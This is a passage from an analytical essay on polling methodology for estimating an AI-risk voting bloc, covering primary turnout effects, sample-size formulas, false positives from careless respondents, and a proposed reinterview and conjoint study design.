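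Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, so a group that reliably turns out makes up more of the electorate. Suppose the district with 300,000 voters in November holds an all-party primary, in which candidates from every party compete on one ballot, and 60,000 people vote, including 60% of the 3,000 AI-risk voters. Their 1,800 votes would be 3% of the total, three times their share in November.

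The magnification equals the bloc's primary turnout divided by overall turnout. In this example, 60% of the bloc voted in the primary, compared with 20% of all November voters, so the bloc's share tripled. If only 20% of the bloc had voted, its share would have stayed at 1%. Low turnout therefore helps a group only if its members vote at a higher rate than other people, and there is no published evidence on whether AI-risk voters do.

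If each party instead holds its own primary with 30,000 voters, the 1,800 make up 3% of each electorate if they split evenly between the parties, or 6% of one if they all belong to the same party. Voters should also switch candidates more easily within a party. If 60% of a 3% bloc switched (again an assumption), the margin would move by 3.6 points, close to the four points by which Alex Bores lost in Manhattan.

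That calculation works only in a two-candidate race. In a crowded primary like the one in Manhattan, many of the voters a candidate gains come from rivals who are further behind. A voter who switched from the third-placed candidate to Bores would have narrowed his gap with the winner by one vote, not two.

### What a poll can detect at 1%

If 1% of a simple random sample of 1,000 people are AI-risk voters, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.6%. In a district with 300,000 voters, that is 1,200 to 4,800 people.

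Weighting widens the margin of error. Echelon Insights reports a margin of ±3.7 points for its poll of 1,012 likely voters, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±3.1. The poll was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 700 people.

Detecting growth takes a bigger sample. Suppose a pollster wants an 80% chance of noticing that the bloc has doubled from 1% to 2%, using the usual 95% confidence level. The number of people needed in each of the two polls is

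> n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 7.84 comes from the chosen confidence level and chance of success. With 0.01 and 0.02, the result is about 2,300 people per poll. With weighting as costly as Echelon's, it is about 3,300. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 would miss the doubling more than half the time.

### False members

Careless answers are a bigger problem than sample size, because interviewing more people doesn't remove them. Assume that 2% of the people outside the bloc carelessly give the answer that counts them in, and that the question catches 80% of true members. If the true share is 1%, a poll of 10,000 people would find:

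| | People | Counted as AI-risk voters |
|---|---|---|
| True members | 100 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 278 |

The poll would show 2.8% instead of 1%, and 71% of the people counted would not belong to the bloc. Any profile of them would therefore mostly describe respondents who weren't paying attention. If the bloc didn't exist, the same poll would still show 2%.

Careless answers also make change harder to detect. If the true share doubled to 2%, the reported share would rise only from 2.8% to 3.6%. A pollster would need about 7,900 people per poll to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and weighting would raise the number needed.

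Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner show in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* that even a low rate of response error can distort estimates for a small group. They imagine a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which one citizen in a thousand mistakenly ticks the non-citizen box. About 19 citizens are then counted as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, about 13 of those 19 will look like non-citizens who voted, even if no actual non-citizen did.

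Ansolabehere and colleagues take their real example from a survey that interviewed the same people in 2010 and 2012. In 2012, 105 respondents said they were not citizens, but 20 of them had said in 2010 that they were citizens. Of the 85 who said both times that they were not citizens, none had a confirmed vote in 2010. The researchers concluded that mistaken answers fully explained another team's finding that some non-citizens had voted.

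That team disagreed, arguing in *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking* (Richman, Earnest and Chattha, 2016) that the evidence of non-citizen voting survived several ways of allowing for error. But they also recommended asking people the same question twice within a survey to identify small groups reliably, so both sides treat repeated answers as a way to find out who really belongs to a rare group.

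The assumed 2% is plausible for a yes-or-no question in an opt-in poll. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reports that Pew found 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents giving untruthful or illogical answers. If they clicked at random, about half of them would choose "yes". Random clicking affects Echelon's 1% less because respondents chose from a long list.

Some survey questions draw far more false claims. Pew Research Center (2020) asked people whether they were following a news story so obscure that hardly any American could have been. Between 15% and 19% of opt-in respondents said they were following it very or fairly closely, as did 8% of people in panels recruited by mailing random addresses. If 8% of people outside the AI-risk constituency claimed that AI would decide their vote, a survey would measure a constituency of 1% as 8.7%, and about nine in ten of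 the people counted would not belong to it.

Careless respondents are hard to screen out. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested trap questions, automated screening by a fraud-detection company, and matching respondents to a voter file. It notes that many trap questions miss bogus respondents and confuse genuine ones. Pew also found that bogus respondents are especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic. An opt-in poll could therefore make AI-first voters look younger than they are.

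### A study that would replace the assumptions

A better study would measure each term in the formula. It could start by interviewing 20,000 registered voters, chosen at random from voter files, no later than the summer before an election. At the 2.4% response rate of the AP's 2024 survey, that would take more than 800,000 invitations.

Interviewers would ask about voting intentions first, before any mention of AI. They would then ask whether respondents supported each of two policies, in random order, followed by a threshold question with Gallup's three answer options:

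- requiring companies to pass a government safety test, aimed at preventing catastrophic accidents and attacks, before releasing their most powerful AI systems
- stopping the construction of new data centers

Someone who made only the data center policy a condition of her vote would count in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

Asking the same question about guns would provide a benchmark. Asking it about something trivial, such as the design of the dollar bill, would help measure careless answering. If 2% said they would only vote for a candidate who shared their views on the dollar bill, researchers could subtract about 2 percentage points from the AI result. They wouldn't have to identify which respondents were careless, a step that tends to go wrong.

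The next step is to reinterview everyone who made AI safety a condition of their vote, along with 2,000 others for comparison. If 1% of the 20,000 are true members and the earlier error rates hold, the first interview would flag 160 true members and 396 false ones. Requiring the same answer twice would leave 128 true members and about eight false ones, if careless answers are independent from one interview to the next. In practice more false ones would remain, because some people always click "yes". Opinions also change more often than citizenship does, so researchers should repeat the question once within the first interview, when a contradiction probably means the person wasn't paying attention, and again some weeks later, when a different answer may mean she changed her mind.

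Voter files would show who voted in past primaries and who turned out this time. That would test the assumed 60% primary turnout, and comparing members with people who had similar voting histories would give an estimate of how many of them the AI issue had newly mobilised. Drawing respondents from the files also avoids the risk of matching them to the wrong records afterward. Ansolabehere and colleagues describe a respondent who was matched to a voting record even though she had said in both interviews that she wasn't registered. They concluded that the match was probably false.

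A conjoint experiment would measure the switching rate by showing members invented Democrats and Republicans whose positions on AI safety and data centers varied separately. Suppose members abandoned their own party's candidate 45% of the time when only the opponent shared their view on AI safety, and 15% of the time when only their own candidate did. The difference, 30 points, is the share whose choice depended on AI. This differs from the 30% in the formula because in a real election many of those people would already agree with their own party's candidate. With about 130 members, the margin of error would be roughly eight points, which is imprecise but much better than a guess.

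Choosing between invented candidates has no real consequences, so the experiment would probably overstate vote switching. Interviewing people after the election would provide a check, but 130 members spread over 435 districts would leave most districts with none. Researchers could do better by drawing a second sample from perhaps ten districts where the candidates clearly disagreed about AI safety, though they would have had trouble finding ten in 2026.
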